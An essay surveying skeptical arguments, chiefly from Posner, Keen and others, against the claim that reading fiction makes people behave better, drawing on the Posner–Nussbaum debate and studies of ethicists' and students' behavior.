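# Skeptical arguments against reading fiction as a way to better conduct

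## What the claim that fiction improves people says

Many novelists, teachers and philosophers have held that reading good fiction makes people behave better towards one another. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner observes in *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997) that almost every respectable person in the late nineteenth century would have agreed. The belief still supports proposals to give novels to law students and future public servants. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, was already expressing doubts in 1890, when he described a Russian lady who weeps over the characters in a play while her coachman is "freezing to death on his seat outside". James thought this was an extreme form of something common, and he explained it by habit. He argued that each time a fine feeling passes without leading to an act, the next one becomes less likely to lead to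 an act, so people who spend too much time on novels and plays train themselves to feel without acting. His remedy was to act on the emotion at once, even if only by speaking kindly to an aunt or giving up a seat on the horse-car.

James offered an anecdote and a theory, but no data on how often theatregoers leave their coachmen in the cold. The example is still useful because the lady does much of what defenders of fiction hope for. She pays attention and the story moves her to tears, yet this does not help her coachman.

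### The claim, step by step

The claim is that reading fiction causes people to act better than they otherwise would. Most versions rely on four steps.

1. The reader becomes absorbed in a story. (Psychologists call the degree of absorption "transportation".)
2. The reader feels with a character, or comes to understand what the character thinks and wants.
3. Something in the reader changes and outlasts the book. It may be an outlook, such as a view of what poor people are like, or a skill, such as noticing when someone is ashamed.
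4. The reader then treats real people better.

James's lady gets through the first two steps and fails at the last. Readers can fail at any step. If, for illustration, seven in ten readers passed each step, only about 24 in a hundred would complete them all, even though each step would work for most of the readers who reached it.

Four modern skeptics dispute different steps in the claim. The philosopher Gregory Currie questions whether the lasting change that fiction is supposed to produce is learning or only persuasion. In *Learning from Fiction*, Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) call their target "easy-going optimism", the assumption that the right kind of fiction will obviously give readers valuable knowledge of the world and the people in it. The literary scholar Suzanne Keen questions whether feeling with a character leads readers to help anybody. Posner accepts that novels can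 widen a reader's understanding of other people, but he denies that this understanding makes anyone kinder or more just. The psychologist Paul Bloom disputes the last step, that readers who are moved to act will act better. He argues that empathy is biased in whom it favors, so a reader moved by it may act badly.

These objections partly conflict. If Keen is right that feeling for characters rarely leads to action, then Bloom has less reason to worry about novels, since a bias that rarely affects conduct does little harm. An answer to one skeptic may therefore leave another's objection unanswered.

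Fiction can also change what people do more directly, by informing them. Posner notes that Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* is reputed to have brought about federal regulation of food processing in the United States. A reader who learns from a novel that the meat is dirty can want it inspected without feeling a bond with any of the characters. The four skeptics need not deny effects of this kind. They dispute the claim that fiction improves conduct through readers' bonds with characters.

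### Empathy and its neighbors

Several things can happen in the second step, and people commonly call most of them "empathy". A novel might show a woman coming home from her husband's funeral and, without thinking, laying the table for two.

One reader feels some of the widow's emptiness. This is empathy in the strict sense, which means sharing another person's feeling or perspective. Scholars call it narrative empathy when the other person is a character in a story. Another reader feels sorry for the widow and wants somebody to come and sit with her. This is empathic concern, also called sympathy or compassion, which means feeling for another person and wanting them to fare better. The reader's feeling need not match hers, since she may be numb while the reader is tender. Keen's handbook entry *Narrative Empathy* describes concern as "I feel for you" and empathy as "I feel with you", and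 adds that concern may or may not follow when a reader shares a character's feeling.

A third reader thinks of a parent in hospital, gets upset, and shuts the book. Psychologists call this personal distress, an unpleasant, self-focused reaction to another's suffering that leads people to turn away. It can look just like compassion to an observer. No one could tell from her tears alone whether James's weeping lady shared a character's grief, pitied the character, or felt personal distress.

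Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think, want and feel. A reader uses it to see that the widow laid the second place out of habit, and that she will snap at her sister for noticing because she is embarrassed. It doesn't require warmth, since a swindler who preys on the newly widowed also needs it, probably more than most people do. Evidence that fiction improves theory of mind would therefore support the second step, and perhaps the third, but it would not show how readers use the improved skill.

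Similar questions now arise about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict words in a very large body of text, including fiction, and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or conversations, for instance to make it answer questions helpfully. Either stage can include stories, so they could affect how the model acts.

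### Two defenders: Nussbaum and Booth

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from Aristotle's idea that acting well depends on seeing a particular situation accurately, and that emotion is part of seeing it. Her favorite example is Henry James's late novel *The Golden Bowl*, whose heroine, Maggie Verver, discovers that her husband is having an affair with her friend Charlotte. Maggie has no manual for deciding which facts matter or how to read the people around her, so she has to improvise, and she learns, among other things, when love requires her not to look too closely. Nussbaum's *Literature and Ethical Theory* (2003) argues that a reader who follows all this does some of the same deliberating. The novel "does not simply represent ethical deliberation, it incites it". Reading is also easier practice than life, because we are biased in our own affairs. When our own interests are involved,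 we may then "at least aim at" the virtues we exercised alongside Maggie. Nussbaum concludes that novels of this sort should be a big part of the education of citizens and public servants. But she holds that reading counts as valuable moral activity only if morality is roughly what Aristotle took it to be, and that a committed utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on overall welfare, has no independent reason to go to Henry James for moral understanding.

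Wayne Booth, a literary critic at the University of Chicago, compared books to friends. According to the University of Waterloo's *Works by and about Booth*, he started from the idea that stories surround us, inescapably, and can do us good or harm. In *The Company We Keep* (1988), he asks of a novel what one might ask of a companion. The University of California Press's summary lists questions such as "Who am I, during the hours of reading or listening?" and what sort of life one leads in such company. On this view, good books improve us as good friends do, by giving us better desires and showing us our failings. "You correct my faults, rebuke my insensitivities", Booth says to such a friend, in a passage quoted in one scholarly review of the book. He thought a critic could not settle a book's worth alone, and he coined the word "coduction" for appraising a book by rereading it, arguing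 with oneself and comparing notes with other readers. Booth was interested in any effect on a reader's character, including conduct, and he was confident that stories affect conduct. Posner quotes him as writing that anyone who has read much narrative with intense engagement "knows" that stories influence behavior. This is weak evidence for a causal claim because it relies on committed readers' testimony about themselves, and people are poor judges of what they would have been like without the books they love.

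### Claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that literature makes us better can mean several things, and the debate goes wrong when one side attacks a version the other does not hold.

Some writers make claims about literature in general. Posner quotes the legal scholar Robin West as saying, "It makes us more moral. It makes us better people." Nussbaum claims much less. She avoids general statements about literature, or even about novels, and says she speaks "only of a few works that I love" and others that may share their relevant properties. Posner accepts that one might pick out some books with a good effect on readers, but objects that they would be "a skewed sample". The two disagree less on this point than their heated exchange suggests. Currie and colleagues point out that listing novels that teach no one anything doesn't help the skeptic's case, because nobody in the dispute thinks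 all fictions teach. A defender of selected books needs to explain what sets them apart and give evidence that they do what she says.

Claims about readers also vary in strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* distinguishes the strong thesis that good art always improves its audience from the more plausible one that it can do so but may not. Nussbaum holds the weaker thesis, and expects the benefit only when readers are immersed in the book and have already learned in childhood to care about others. One cruel person who has read many good books would refute the strong thesis but not the weak one. The weak thesis would be true even if only one reader in a thousand became a little kinder, but no school or law faculty would change its courses for that. The thesis worth testing is the intermediate one that certain books, read in ordinary conditions, make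 a fair number of readers behave somewhat better.

Changing people is also different from improving them. Plato and the Puritans distrusted imaginative literature, presumably because they thought it could affect people for the worse. Booth's comparison leaves room for the same worry, since people pick up bad habits from friends as well as good ones. Similarly, Currie and colleagues remark that a person who comes to believe that the earth is flat has changed their mind but has not learned anything. So a defender needs evidence that a novel shifted its readers' attitudes or behavior, and also a reason to think the shift was for the better.

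The last confusion is between an effect on readers and a standard for judging books. "Ethical criticism", the usual name for judging literature partly by its moral content or its moral effect on readers, covers both. The philosopher Berys Gaut defends a standard he calls ethicism, which holds that a work expressing reprehensible attitudes is to that extent worse as art, though it may still be great on other grounds. He says explicitly that this does not entail that good art improves people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general idea with *Triumph of the Will*, the film that glorifies Hitler and the Nazi regime. A viewer can admire the camera work and still count the film's central vision as a flaw, without knowing whether it converted anyone. Likewise, a clumsy, preachy novel might make its readers more generous and still be a bad novel. Posner argues that a book's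 moral views should not count for or against it as literature, and also that immersion in literature does not make us better people. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, and only the second bears on how readers behave.

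## Posner's argument that literature does not make better people

Posner wrote *Against Ethical Criticism* while he was a federal appeals judge, and he aimed it mainly at lawyers. American legal scholars in the "law and literature" movement were recommending novels and poems to lawyers and judges, often hoping to improve them morally as well as professionally. Anne Goldstein, for example, suggested that lawyers could learn to represent lesbian clients better by reading books with lesbian characters. Richard Weisberg treated the novels he discussed as defenses against another Holocaust. Posner also argued against Nussbaum and Booth.

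Posner defends three theses:

1. Immersion in literature does not make us better citizens or better people.
2. A book's moral views make it neither better nor worse as literature.
3. An author's moral character and opinions should not affect how we value the work.

Only the first of Posner's three theses is about conduct, and the other two are about how critics should judge books. He moves back and forth among all three, so readers have to separate his arguments about behavior from those about taste.

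### What Posner concedes

Posner's first thesis is narrower than it sounds, because he grants that books can change conduct by informing people. *The Jungle* is one of his examples. He also credits Koestler, Orwell and Solzhenitsyn, among others, with exposing the horrors of communism, and says few people doubt the effect of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel, on the movement to abolish slavery. He grants too that literature contains wisdom, and that people who know it well use it as a template for their own lives. For example, when a long-winded lawyer talks into his court's lunch hour, Posner thinks of Alexander Pope's lines about hungry judges who hurry to pass sentence so the jury can dine.

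Posner concedes that Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* changed conduct, which is awkward for his argument. Her Northern readers already knew that slavery existed, so much of what she added was probably feeling for particular slaves. If so, the book changed conduct through readers' attachment to its characters, as Posner's opponents say literature does. Posner answers that the novel has not survived as literature and now has only historical interest, so its success is little evidence of how Shakespeare or Henry James affects people. This is a good reply to a writer like Robin West, who claimed that literature in general makes us better, but not to a teacher who only wants books that improve conduct, whether or not they are great. Posner also accepts the novel's influence because of its reputation, which is a lower standard of evidence than the one he holds Nussbaum to.

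### Cultured people who behave badly

Posner's main example is Germany, which people often called the most cultured nation in the world. Its culture did not protect it from the Kaiser or from Hitler. Cultured Germans served both regimes, many enthusiastically, and Thomas Mann, whom Posner ranks as the country's greatest novelist, publicly supported Imperial Germany in the First World War. Posner also quotes the critic K. K. Ruthven, who observed that professors of literature do not seem to lead better lives than others and often show "unbecoming virulence" about each other's failings.

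Posner's most pointed case is Oliver Wendell Holmes, probably the best-read judge in the history of the US Supreme Court. Holmes wrote the opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) that upheld compulsory sterilization with the words "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Posner imagines an ethical critic protesting that Holmes should have steeped himself in William Blake and Jane Austen instead of Darwin. In a footnote, Posner cites a 1923 letter as evidence that Holmes did read Austen.

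Holmes and Mann are counterexamples only to the strong thesis that literature always improves its readers, which Nussbaum does not hold. Posner's broader argument is that immersion in literature does not make people better, because the people most immersed in it are not better on average than everyone else.

Posner has little evidence that cultured people are no better than others on average. He relies on Ruthven's impression of his colleagues and on a comparison of Germany with the "philistine" United States, two countries that differed in many ways besides their reading. Even if he is right about the averages, it doesn't follow that reading has no effect, because readers and non-readers may differ in other ways.

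An invented example shows how this can happen. A town has 200 keen novel readers and 200 people who never open a novel, and a researcher counts how many in each group stop to help a stranger who has dropped her shopping. Without novels, 60 percent of unhurried people and 20 percent of harried people would stop. Reading novels raises each figure by ten percentage points. But the readers tend to have demanding jobs, and three-quarters of them are harried, compared with half of the non-readers.

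| | Unhurried people who helped | Harried people who helped | Total who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 35 of 50 | 45 of 150 | 80 of 200 |
| Non-readers | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

The researcher finds that 40 percent of each group helped and concludes that novels have no effect. But only 60 of the readers would have helped if they had never read novels, so the novels produced 20 extra helpers. The researcher could make the opposite error if the readers were the people with more free time, because novels would then appear to make them kinder even if they had no effect. Comparing people who chose to read with people who chose not to is therefore weak evidence for either side. A researcher could avoid the problem by assigning the reading at random.

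The group argument still has some force against anyone who expects large effects. A very large benefit could vanish in this way only if the readers started out much worse than their neighbors, which is hard to believe of English professors. Many of them have also spent decades reading the sort of books that Nussbaum and Booth recommend, and if those books greatly improved conduct, someone would probably have noticed.

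Posner also says that immersion in literature can breed feelings of superiority, alienation and resentment. If he is right, literature does affect conduct, and a group average near zero could result from some readers improving while others got worse. A teacher would then have a reason to find out which readers it helps and which it harms.

Nussbaum replied in *Exactly and Responsibly* (1998) that she and Booth are talking about "the interaction between novel and mind during the time of reading" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They expect a good novel to have a good influence, other things being equal, but they do not claim that reading will outweigh the rest of a person's life, or that it is more likely to if the person reads more. She adds that reading done "as a painful duty" doesn't count. So an English professor who reads *Middlemarch* for work and feuds with a colleague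 is not a counterexample.

The encyclopedia's article judges that her position stands up quite well to Posner's objections. But it is less useful to people who want novels in law schools, because a law student with a paper due on *Hard Times* is likely to read it as a painful duty. Any effect the novel has during reading may also fade before the student has a client. William James's Russian lady was presumably immersed in the play she wept over, yet she left her coachman freezing outside.

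### A canon full of cruelty

Posner also calls the world of literature "a moral anarchy." He argues that the classics are full of things that we regard as atrocities and that their authors apparently approved of. His examples are rape, pillage and slavery in the *Iliad*, misogyny in the *Oresteia*, and anti-Semitism in countless works, including some by Shakespeare and Dickens.

Most of this serves his second thesis, that we can admire such books anyway, but it also bears indirectly on conduct. Posner doesn't believe that books pass on their values easily, so he isn't arguing that a canon like this one does as much harm as good. He says that most readers accept obsolete ethics in an old book as calmly as they accept obsolete weapons, and they do not come away from Homer in favor of slavery. If readers can enjoy the *Iliad* without absorbing its morals, they can presumably enjoy *Hard Times*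 the same way. This supports the first thesis better than the list of atrocities does, but readers may resist a view that everyone around them rejects and still absorb one that seems plausible to them.

Nussbaum thinks novels are a special case because the form encourages readers to feel concern and respect for anyone whose story it tells, which puts it in some tension with inequality. Posner replies by going through a long list of great novelists. He says Dostoevsky and Evelyn Waugh disparage the modern project of liberty and equality, while Austen, Henry James, Edith Wharton and Proust tend to write about leisured people who live off the labor of a mass of others "at whose existence the novelist barely hints". He allows for exceptions, such as Wharton's *The House of Mirth*. He classifies these writers quickly, and critics could dispute most of his judgments, but he has found a real weakness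 in Nussbaum's argument. Readers are encouraged to care only about the characters whose story the novelist chooses to tell, so a novel can give hundreds of pages of concern to Maggie Verver and none to her maids.

A book's effect on readers is also hard to predict from the morality that a careful critic finds in it. Gøttcke (2018), in *How (not) to justify ethical criticism*, discusses Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, a novel that has sold more than 65 million copies. Its hero, a poor shepherd, learns that following his destiny is his only real obligation and that true love never keeps a man from pursuing it. Gøttcke finds this abominable, since it would excuse a man who left his wife and children to become a film star. Yet he doubts that the book turns readers into bad husbands. Most people read superficially and don't notice the message, he says, and some may take courage from the story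 and work their way out of poverty. Gøttcke offers this as a possibility and has no data on Coelho's readers. If he is right, Posner can no more infer harm from a cruel book than Nussbaum can infer benefit from a humane one.

### Choosing books that already agree

Posner's objection to Nussbaum's choice of books is the most original part of his essay. He thinks she picks novels that match the morals she already has and then presents them as a source of moral insight. He makes the case with *The Golden Bowl*, *Native Son* and *Othello*.

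Nussbaum reads *The Golden Bowl* as a story of moral growth, in which Maggie has to learn to see herself as imperfect and saves her marriage with great tact. Posner accepts this as one reading and offers others. A reader can side with the adulterers, since Charlotte loses the man she loves to a woman whose advantage is money. A reader can despise the prince for marrying for money and think Maggie feeble for taking him back. Maggie's closeness to her father may seem unhealthy, as may the way they condescend to their poorer spouses. Or James may have been showing that women should not make a career of marriage. Nothing in the novel forces a choice between these readings. Posner adds in a footnote that Nussbaum later criticized Maggie and her father for treating their spouses "as fine antique furniture".

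If one careful reader can see the same heroine both as a model of tact and as a person who treats her husband as furniture, then readers who want to know how to act must decide for themselves. This weakens the view that the novel teaches a moral lesson, which Posner thinks is what Nussbaum and Booth ultimately want. It is a weaker objection to Nussbaum's claim that readers benefit from the practice of deliberating alongside Maggie, since a hard case with several defensible answers might be good for that. The philosopher Noël Carroll, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites in her defense, calls this the cultivation approach. He thinks that moral education includes sharpening perception, imagination and reflection as well as learning true propositions about morality.

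Practice usually improves people when they find out that they have made a mistake, as a chess player who misjudges a position does by losing the game. But a reader who misjudges Maggie may finish the book as pleased with her own insight as a reader who got it right. Posner's rival readings therefore give a reason not to assume that reading works as practice, though they don't show that it is useless.

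His second case is about race. In *Poetic Justice*, her book on novels and public life, Nussbaum uses Richard Wright's *Native Son* (1940) to arouse sympathy for the poorest black men in American cities. Its protagonist, Bigger Thomas, is a twenty-year-old from the Chicago slums who kills a white woman, probably by accident, and burns her body in a furnace. He later rapes and murders his black girlfriend. The courts condemn him to death for the first killing but never charge him with the second. Wright invites us to see Bigger's violence as the product of white bigotry. Posner thinks the early chapters are superb and the rest strident and implausible. Nussbaum takes from the novel the lesson that social hatred deforms people, which Posner calls "an old lesson, one we have learned by heart".

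Posner argues that Nussbaum chose a much lesser work over *Othello*, which also has a black man who kills a white woman, because its message was reliable and nobody could trust *Othello* to teach the right thing. Shakespeare's play contains racist and sexist attitudes that nothing in it refutes, and he may have meant his audience to find the marriage of Othello and Desdemona unnatural, though Posner admits that he is guessing about that. Posner also gives safer readings, in which the play is about misunderstanding between the sexes or the jealousy of an older man with a young wife. A teacher who wanted to reduce prejudice could not be sure which reading her students would adopt. Posner concludes that "there is nothing morally improving in literature itself", and that the novels Nussbaum uses illustrate her moral position but did nothing to shape it.

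As a test, Posner suggests that someone who really thought of literature as a source of ethical insight would compare books with opposing outlooks. She would pair *Native Son* with John Buchan's imperial adventure *Prester John*, for example, or E. M. Forster's *Maurice*, a novel sympathetic to homosexuals, with Mann's "Death in Venice".

The selection argument counts against the idea that critics get their morals from novels. A critic who sorts books by whether they are humane must already have an idea of what is humane. But the books she chooses could still affect people who don't share her views. Doctors know what health is before they prescribe a medicine, and they choose the medicine because they expect it to improve health. Nussbaum could likewise choose *Native Son* to serve a moral end she already has, and it might do some good to a student who has never thought about how Bigger came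 to be as he is.

In her 1998 reply, Nussbaum reminds Posner that she makes claims only for selected books. *Love's Knowledge* is about what certain novels add to moral philosophy, and *Poetic Justice* is about how literature "of a carefully specified sort" can help citizens deliberate. Posner took this selectivity as an admission, but it was a premise of her argument. She also rejects the suggestion that she dismisses other ways of reading. Someone who makes a career of playing the clarinet, she says, need not think the flute "an instrument not worth playing".

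Even if carefully chosen novels improve people, the benefit may come from their message rather than from the fiction. In that case, a memoir or a good piece of journalism about the Chicago slums might do as well. Posner thinks it might do better, because a reader who dislikes what a novelist shows can dismiss it as made up. People with worse aims can also choose novels for their message. If *Native Son* can make a reader more sympathetic to black Americans, *Prester John* can presumably make another reader more sympathetic to colonial rule.

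Posner also raises a practical objection, that the canon contains few sympathetic portraits of the groups lawyers most need to understand. Nearly all the works accepted as literature are at least a few decades old, and most are far older, while the legal profession's concern with discrimination is recent. He is right about the canon, but a law professor can assign a novel that came out last year, even if it is not yet accepted as literature.

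### Understanding people and treating them well

Posner agrees with Nussbaum about some of the psychology. He thinks literature can give readers an approximation of feelings they have never had. In *King Lear*, we feel something of what the failing king, his wicked daughters, his good daughter and the blinded earl feel.

Posner says that "empathy is amoral." A reader may learn to see from the point of view of Macbeth, a torturer, or even Hitler, who appears in Richard Hughes's novel *The Fox in the Attic*. She can also use what she learns for any purpose. "Great demagogues understand people all too well," Posner says, and a reader who comes to understand naive and generous people through fiction may become better at exploiting them. He thinks Nussbaum is repeating an old mistake of Socrates, who held that people do wrong only because they do not know what is right.

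Posner conflates narrative empathy, such as sharing Lear's despair, with theory of mind. The demagogue, like the swindler who preys on widows, can use theory of mind without any warmth, so he is poor evidence about empathy in the strict sense. Posner's examples of wicked characters are more relevant to empathy, but they show only that a reader can share a murderer's outlook while reading, not that she keeps it afterward.

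A tool that people can use well or badly is "amoral" in Posner's sense, but it may still do good on the whole if most of its users mean well. Consider a manager who would gladly give a grieving employee a lighter week but has not noticed the grief. A novel that made her more observant would make her behave better. But a manager who was looking for weak employees to push out would become more dangerous after reading the same novel. The average effect depends on how many readers resemble each manager, and neither Posner nor Nussbaum has an estimate of that.

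Her reply accepts his premise. She agrees that empathy is not enough to motivate good action and says that she never thought it was. Since she expects the benefit only in people who learned in childhood to care about others, novels would mostly help people who are already fairly decent. That answers the charge of Socratic naivety, but it gives up on the reader whom we would most like to reform. (Bloom's complaint, that empathy is biased, would apply to decent people too.)

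Nussbaum also accuses Posner of contradicting himself. Posner writes that literature "helps us make sense of our lives". He also writes that a poem by Donne won't persuade anyone that love matters most, but may help a reader realize that she already thinks so. Nussbaum answers that this is what she has "been saying all along". By "moral" she means everything that bears on how one should live, including love, time, pain and death, and in that sense Posner does give literature a moral role.

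She has found a real inconsistency, and part of the quarrel is about what the word means. But Posner's original essay has a good response on conduct. A reader may discover a self that is nothing to be proud of. She may find, for example, that the poem she responds to is Yeats's "Under Ben Bulben", with its stanza in praise of war. Helping people to become what they are, an idea Posner takes from Nietzsche, improves their behavior only if what they are is better than how they have been acting.

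### Booth's friends and Posner's second essay

Posner does not object to Booth's comparison of books to friends, but he doubts that friendship makes people good. "Are bad people characteristically friendless?" he asks. Literature offers many friends, and plenty of them are scoundrels. He thinks the scoundrels are unlikely to lead a reader astray and that the good friends are also unlikely to improve her.

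Booth answered Posner directly in *Why Banning Ethical Criticism Is a Serious Mistake* (1998), which defends judging literature ethically. As the title suggests, it is mainly about what critics may do, the subject of Posner's second thesis. In related work, Booth argues that critics cannot avoid moral judgment. Danilovich (2024), in *The Ethical (Re)Turn*, quotes him as holding that every work exhibits "its author's implied judgements about how to live". A critic who sets those judgments aside as irrelevant is therefore making his own judgment about what matters. Posner partly admits this when he writes that the aesthetic outlook "is a moral outlook", one that values tolerance, curiosity and the private sphere. This is a strong objection to the second thesis, but it doesn't answer the first, because every novel could be full of moral judgments and still leave its readers unchanged.

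Booth mostly asserts his view about conduct rather than arguing for it. He writes that when we really engage with characters and their choices, ethical changes occur in us, "for good or ill–especially when we are young". Both he and Posner gave the last clause too little attention. Posner's examples are judges, professors and lawyers. If stories shape character mainly in childhood, comparing well-read adults with other adults is a bad way to detect the effect, since nearly everyone hears stories as a child. But law school would then also be far too late to start using literature to improve character.

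Gøttcke admires Booth and wants to keep ethical criticism, but he thinks Booth should stop defending it by appealing to its effects. Booth himself says that the same book affects people differently according to their age and circumstances. Sartre's *Nausea* could awaken one teenager and cause another to break down, and nobody can tell from the text which will happen. Gøttcke also notices that critics who worry about influence ought to study the most widely read books, such as Stephen King's novels and *Fifty Shades of Grey*, but they usually write about the classics. He defends ethical criticism on the grounds that an author asks for a reader's attention and puts forward a view of what matters, so a serious reader should respond to that view and may say it is wrong. This justification would stand even if reading never changed anyone's behavior.

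Posner responded to both critics in *Against Ethical Criticism: Part Two* (1998). Dong and Yang, in *The Debate between Posner and Nussbaum*, describe it as a further argument for his original position. The political theorist Simon Stow later argued in "Unbecoming Virulence" that the participants' political differences had heavily influenced the debate. His title is a phrase that Posner had borrowed to describe professors of literature.

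### Does discussing ethics improve behavior?

Posner also rejects a fallback argument for Nussbaum, that even if reading *The Golden Bowl* does little by itself, people improve by arguing afterwards about what Maggie should have done. "There is no evidence that talking about ethical issues improves ethical performance", he writes, and he claims that moral philosophers, their students, literary critics and English majors are no more moral than their peers in other fields. He cited no data for the comparison, though philosophers have since collected some.

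In *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, compared how often philosophy books had gone missing from academic libraries. Obscure ethics books, which mainly professors and advanced students borrow, were about 50 percent more likely to be missing than similar books in other areas of philosophy. This evidence is not conclusive, since nobody knows who took the books.

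A larger, later study, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. It asked about voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and organs, keeping in touch with one's mother, answering students' emails, and a few other matters. For some of these, Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked actual behavior, for instance through voting records. The ethicists held stricter views on several issues but did not behave clearly better on any. The gap between views and behavior was striking for meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal,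 a rate not clearly different from those of the other groups.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where the German-speaking ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them.

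These results support what Posner said about moral philosophers, and they are much better evidence than Ruthven's remark about professors of literature. One weakness is that the groups compared were self-selected, and some people may go into ethics because they find it hard to be good.

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet, and Peter Singer then ran a study that avoids this problem. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to one of two topics. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a related video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The control group did the same with charitable giving. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, covering purchases before and after the class. The share of purchases of at least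 $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the control group. In the meat group, 43 percent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the control group.

The same three researchers ran a follow-up with 730 students, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). This time all the students studied the ethics of meat, and half also saw a film with footage from factory farms. Meat purchases fell from 30 to 23 percent among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could get, and the film made no detectable difference. The follow-up is weaker evidence that the class caused the fall, because no group studied another topic, but the fall was the same size as in the first study.

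Posner's flat statement that there is no evidence is out of date. An ordinary class can change what students do, at least for a while and in the campus restaurant. People who see nothing wrong with eating meat will not consider the change an improvement, but it is in the direction the class argued for. It also fits with the surveys of professors better than it first appears to, because a drop of seven points is easy to miss when comparing people who chose to study ethics with people who did not, just as the 20 extra helpers went unnoticed in the invented town.

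The classes offer Nussbaum only limited support, because the students read a philosopher's argument about one specific act, which they could stop doing at their next meal. *The Golden Bowl* contains no such argument, and Posner counts at least half a dozen views its readers could take of what Maggie should have done.

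## Keen on the gap between feeling for characters and helping people

Suzanne Keen, a friendlier skeptic than Posner, defends popular novels that make people cry and thinks literature professors are wrong to look down on them. In *Empathy and the Novel*, Keen (2007) accepts that readers feel with characters. But she finds the case that these feelings lead readers to help real people inconclusive, and she thinks defenders of the novel have exaggerated it.

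Keen based this judgment on existing evidence rather than an experiment of her own. She reviewed psychologists' research on empathy, three centuries of argument about novels, and readers' testimony about themselves, and concluded that nobody had demonstrated the link. She had already said so in her 2006 article "A Theory of Narrative Empathy", which she reprinted in *Theories of Narrative Empathy*, part of a 2022 collection of her essays. There she writes that the supposed links between novel reading, empathy and altruism have "not yet been proven to exist". Keen could therefore be right even if novels do make some readers kinder, and good new evidence could overturn her conclusion.

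Students told Keen that some novels had changed how they behaved, but the changes they described were limited to their own families and communities, even when the characters came from distant cultures. Keen also mentions a group of Danish students who read Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* and did not change their minds about immigrants. The novel's fantasy, irony and ornate style may have limited its effect. She suspects that realistic novels about hard lives arouse more empathy, but notes that nobody had studied how empathy varies with genre.

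In *Narrative Empathy*, Keen repeats that feeling for characters does not often lead to "documented altruistic action". The literary scholar Patrick Colm Hogan objects that she asks too much of readers by expecting "moral heroism". Keen replies that she took the standard from the people she criticizes, among them Nussbaum and the psychologist Martin Hoffman. Her reply is fair, since anyone who promises that novels form good citizens of the world should expect questions about what those citizens do. But a reader who becomes slightly more patient with her father-in-law leaves no record of it, so the lack of documented cases counts mainly against claims of large effects.

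### Why it is easy to feel for someone who does not exist

Keen explains the gap by readers' knowledge that characters are invented. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Real people in trouble can ask for help, so we are often guarded with them.
2. A character cannot ask for anything. Readers who know that a story is fiction drop their guard and feel more freely.
3. Those readers also know that there is nobody to help, so their feeling brings no duty to act.

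Knowing that a story is fictional makes empathy easier but also removes the reason to act on it. Keen ends the first chapter of her book with an email, a handwritten letter and a passage from a novel to show how fictionality affects a reader's response. Suppose each were about a widow who cannot pay her son's school fees. The email might be a fraud. The letter might be genuine, which is harder for the reader, who then has to decide how much money to send. Only the reader of the novel can feel sorry for the widow without having to decide whether to believe her or how much to give.

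Keen calls this a "no-strings attached opportunity", a phrase quoted in *Is there truth in fiction?*, a study of readers' responses to fiction about dementia. Members of the study's reading groups confirmed that fiction gave them a useful distance from the subject as well as a powerful involvement in it. In *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?*, Bal and Veltkamp (2013) similarly contrast fiction with newspapers, where a sad report may make readers feel obliged to help the victims. In a 2022 afterword, partly reprinted in Miller's *The Art and Science of Empathy*, Keen writes that readers can indulge their feelings safely because the character "can't turn around and ask for help".

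Keen's argument also explains William James's example of the Russian lady who weeps at a play while her coachman freezes outside, and it does so without James's theory of habit. The lady could weep freely because the characters could not ask her for help, as the coachman might have.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that readers feel more freely because they know a story is fiction. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) tested a similar claim with more than 1,700 people, most of them native speakers of Dutch. Each person read one of four short stories, which the researchers described to some readers as based on true events and to others as fictional. They found no evidence that the label affected how much readers liked the story or how absorbed they were in it, including how involved they felt with the protagonist. They suggest that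 earlier studies found differences because they compared newspapers with novels, which people read for different purposes and in different ways.

This result does not necessarily count against Keen. She thinks readers become guarded when they expect a demand, not merely when they believe a story is true, and a story "based on true events" need not demand anything of them. A better test would add an appeal for money to some of the stories and check whether the readers who believed them true became cooler towards the protagonist.

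Research that Keen herself cites raises another difficulty. The psychologists Richard Gerrig and David Rapp argue that readers take in stories much as they take in real information, and must make an effort to disbelieve them. If so, a reader absorbed in a novel may hardly use her knowledge that it is fiction, and her guard must be down for some other reason, such as the quality of the writing. But when she puts the book down and would have to go and help somebody, she will still remember that the characters are invented.

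Keen has since softened her position on nonfiction. Readers kept telling her that memoirs and biographies moved them as intensely as novels did, and in *Theories of Narrative Empathy* she agrees that writing about real lives can also evoke empathy. This makes Posner's preference for memoirs look stronger. If a true account of life in a refugee camp is as moving as a novel about one, it has the advantage that the camp may still exist and its residents may still need help.

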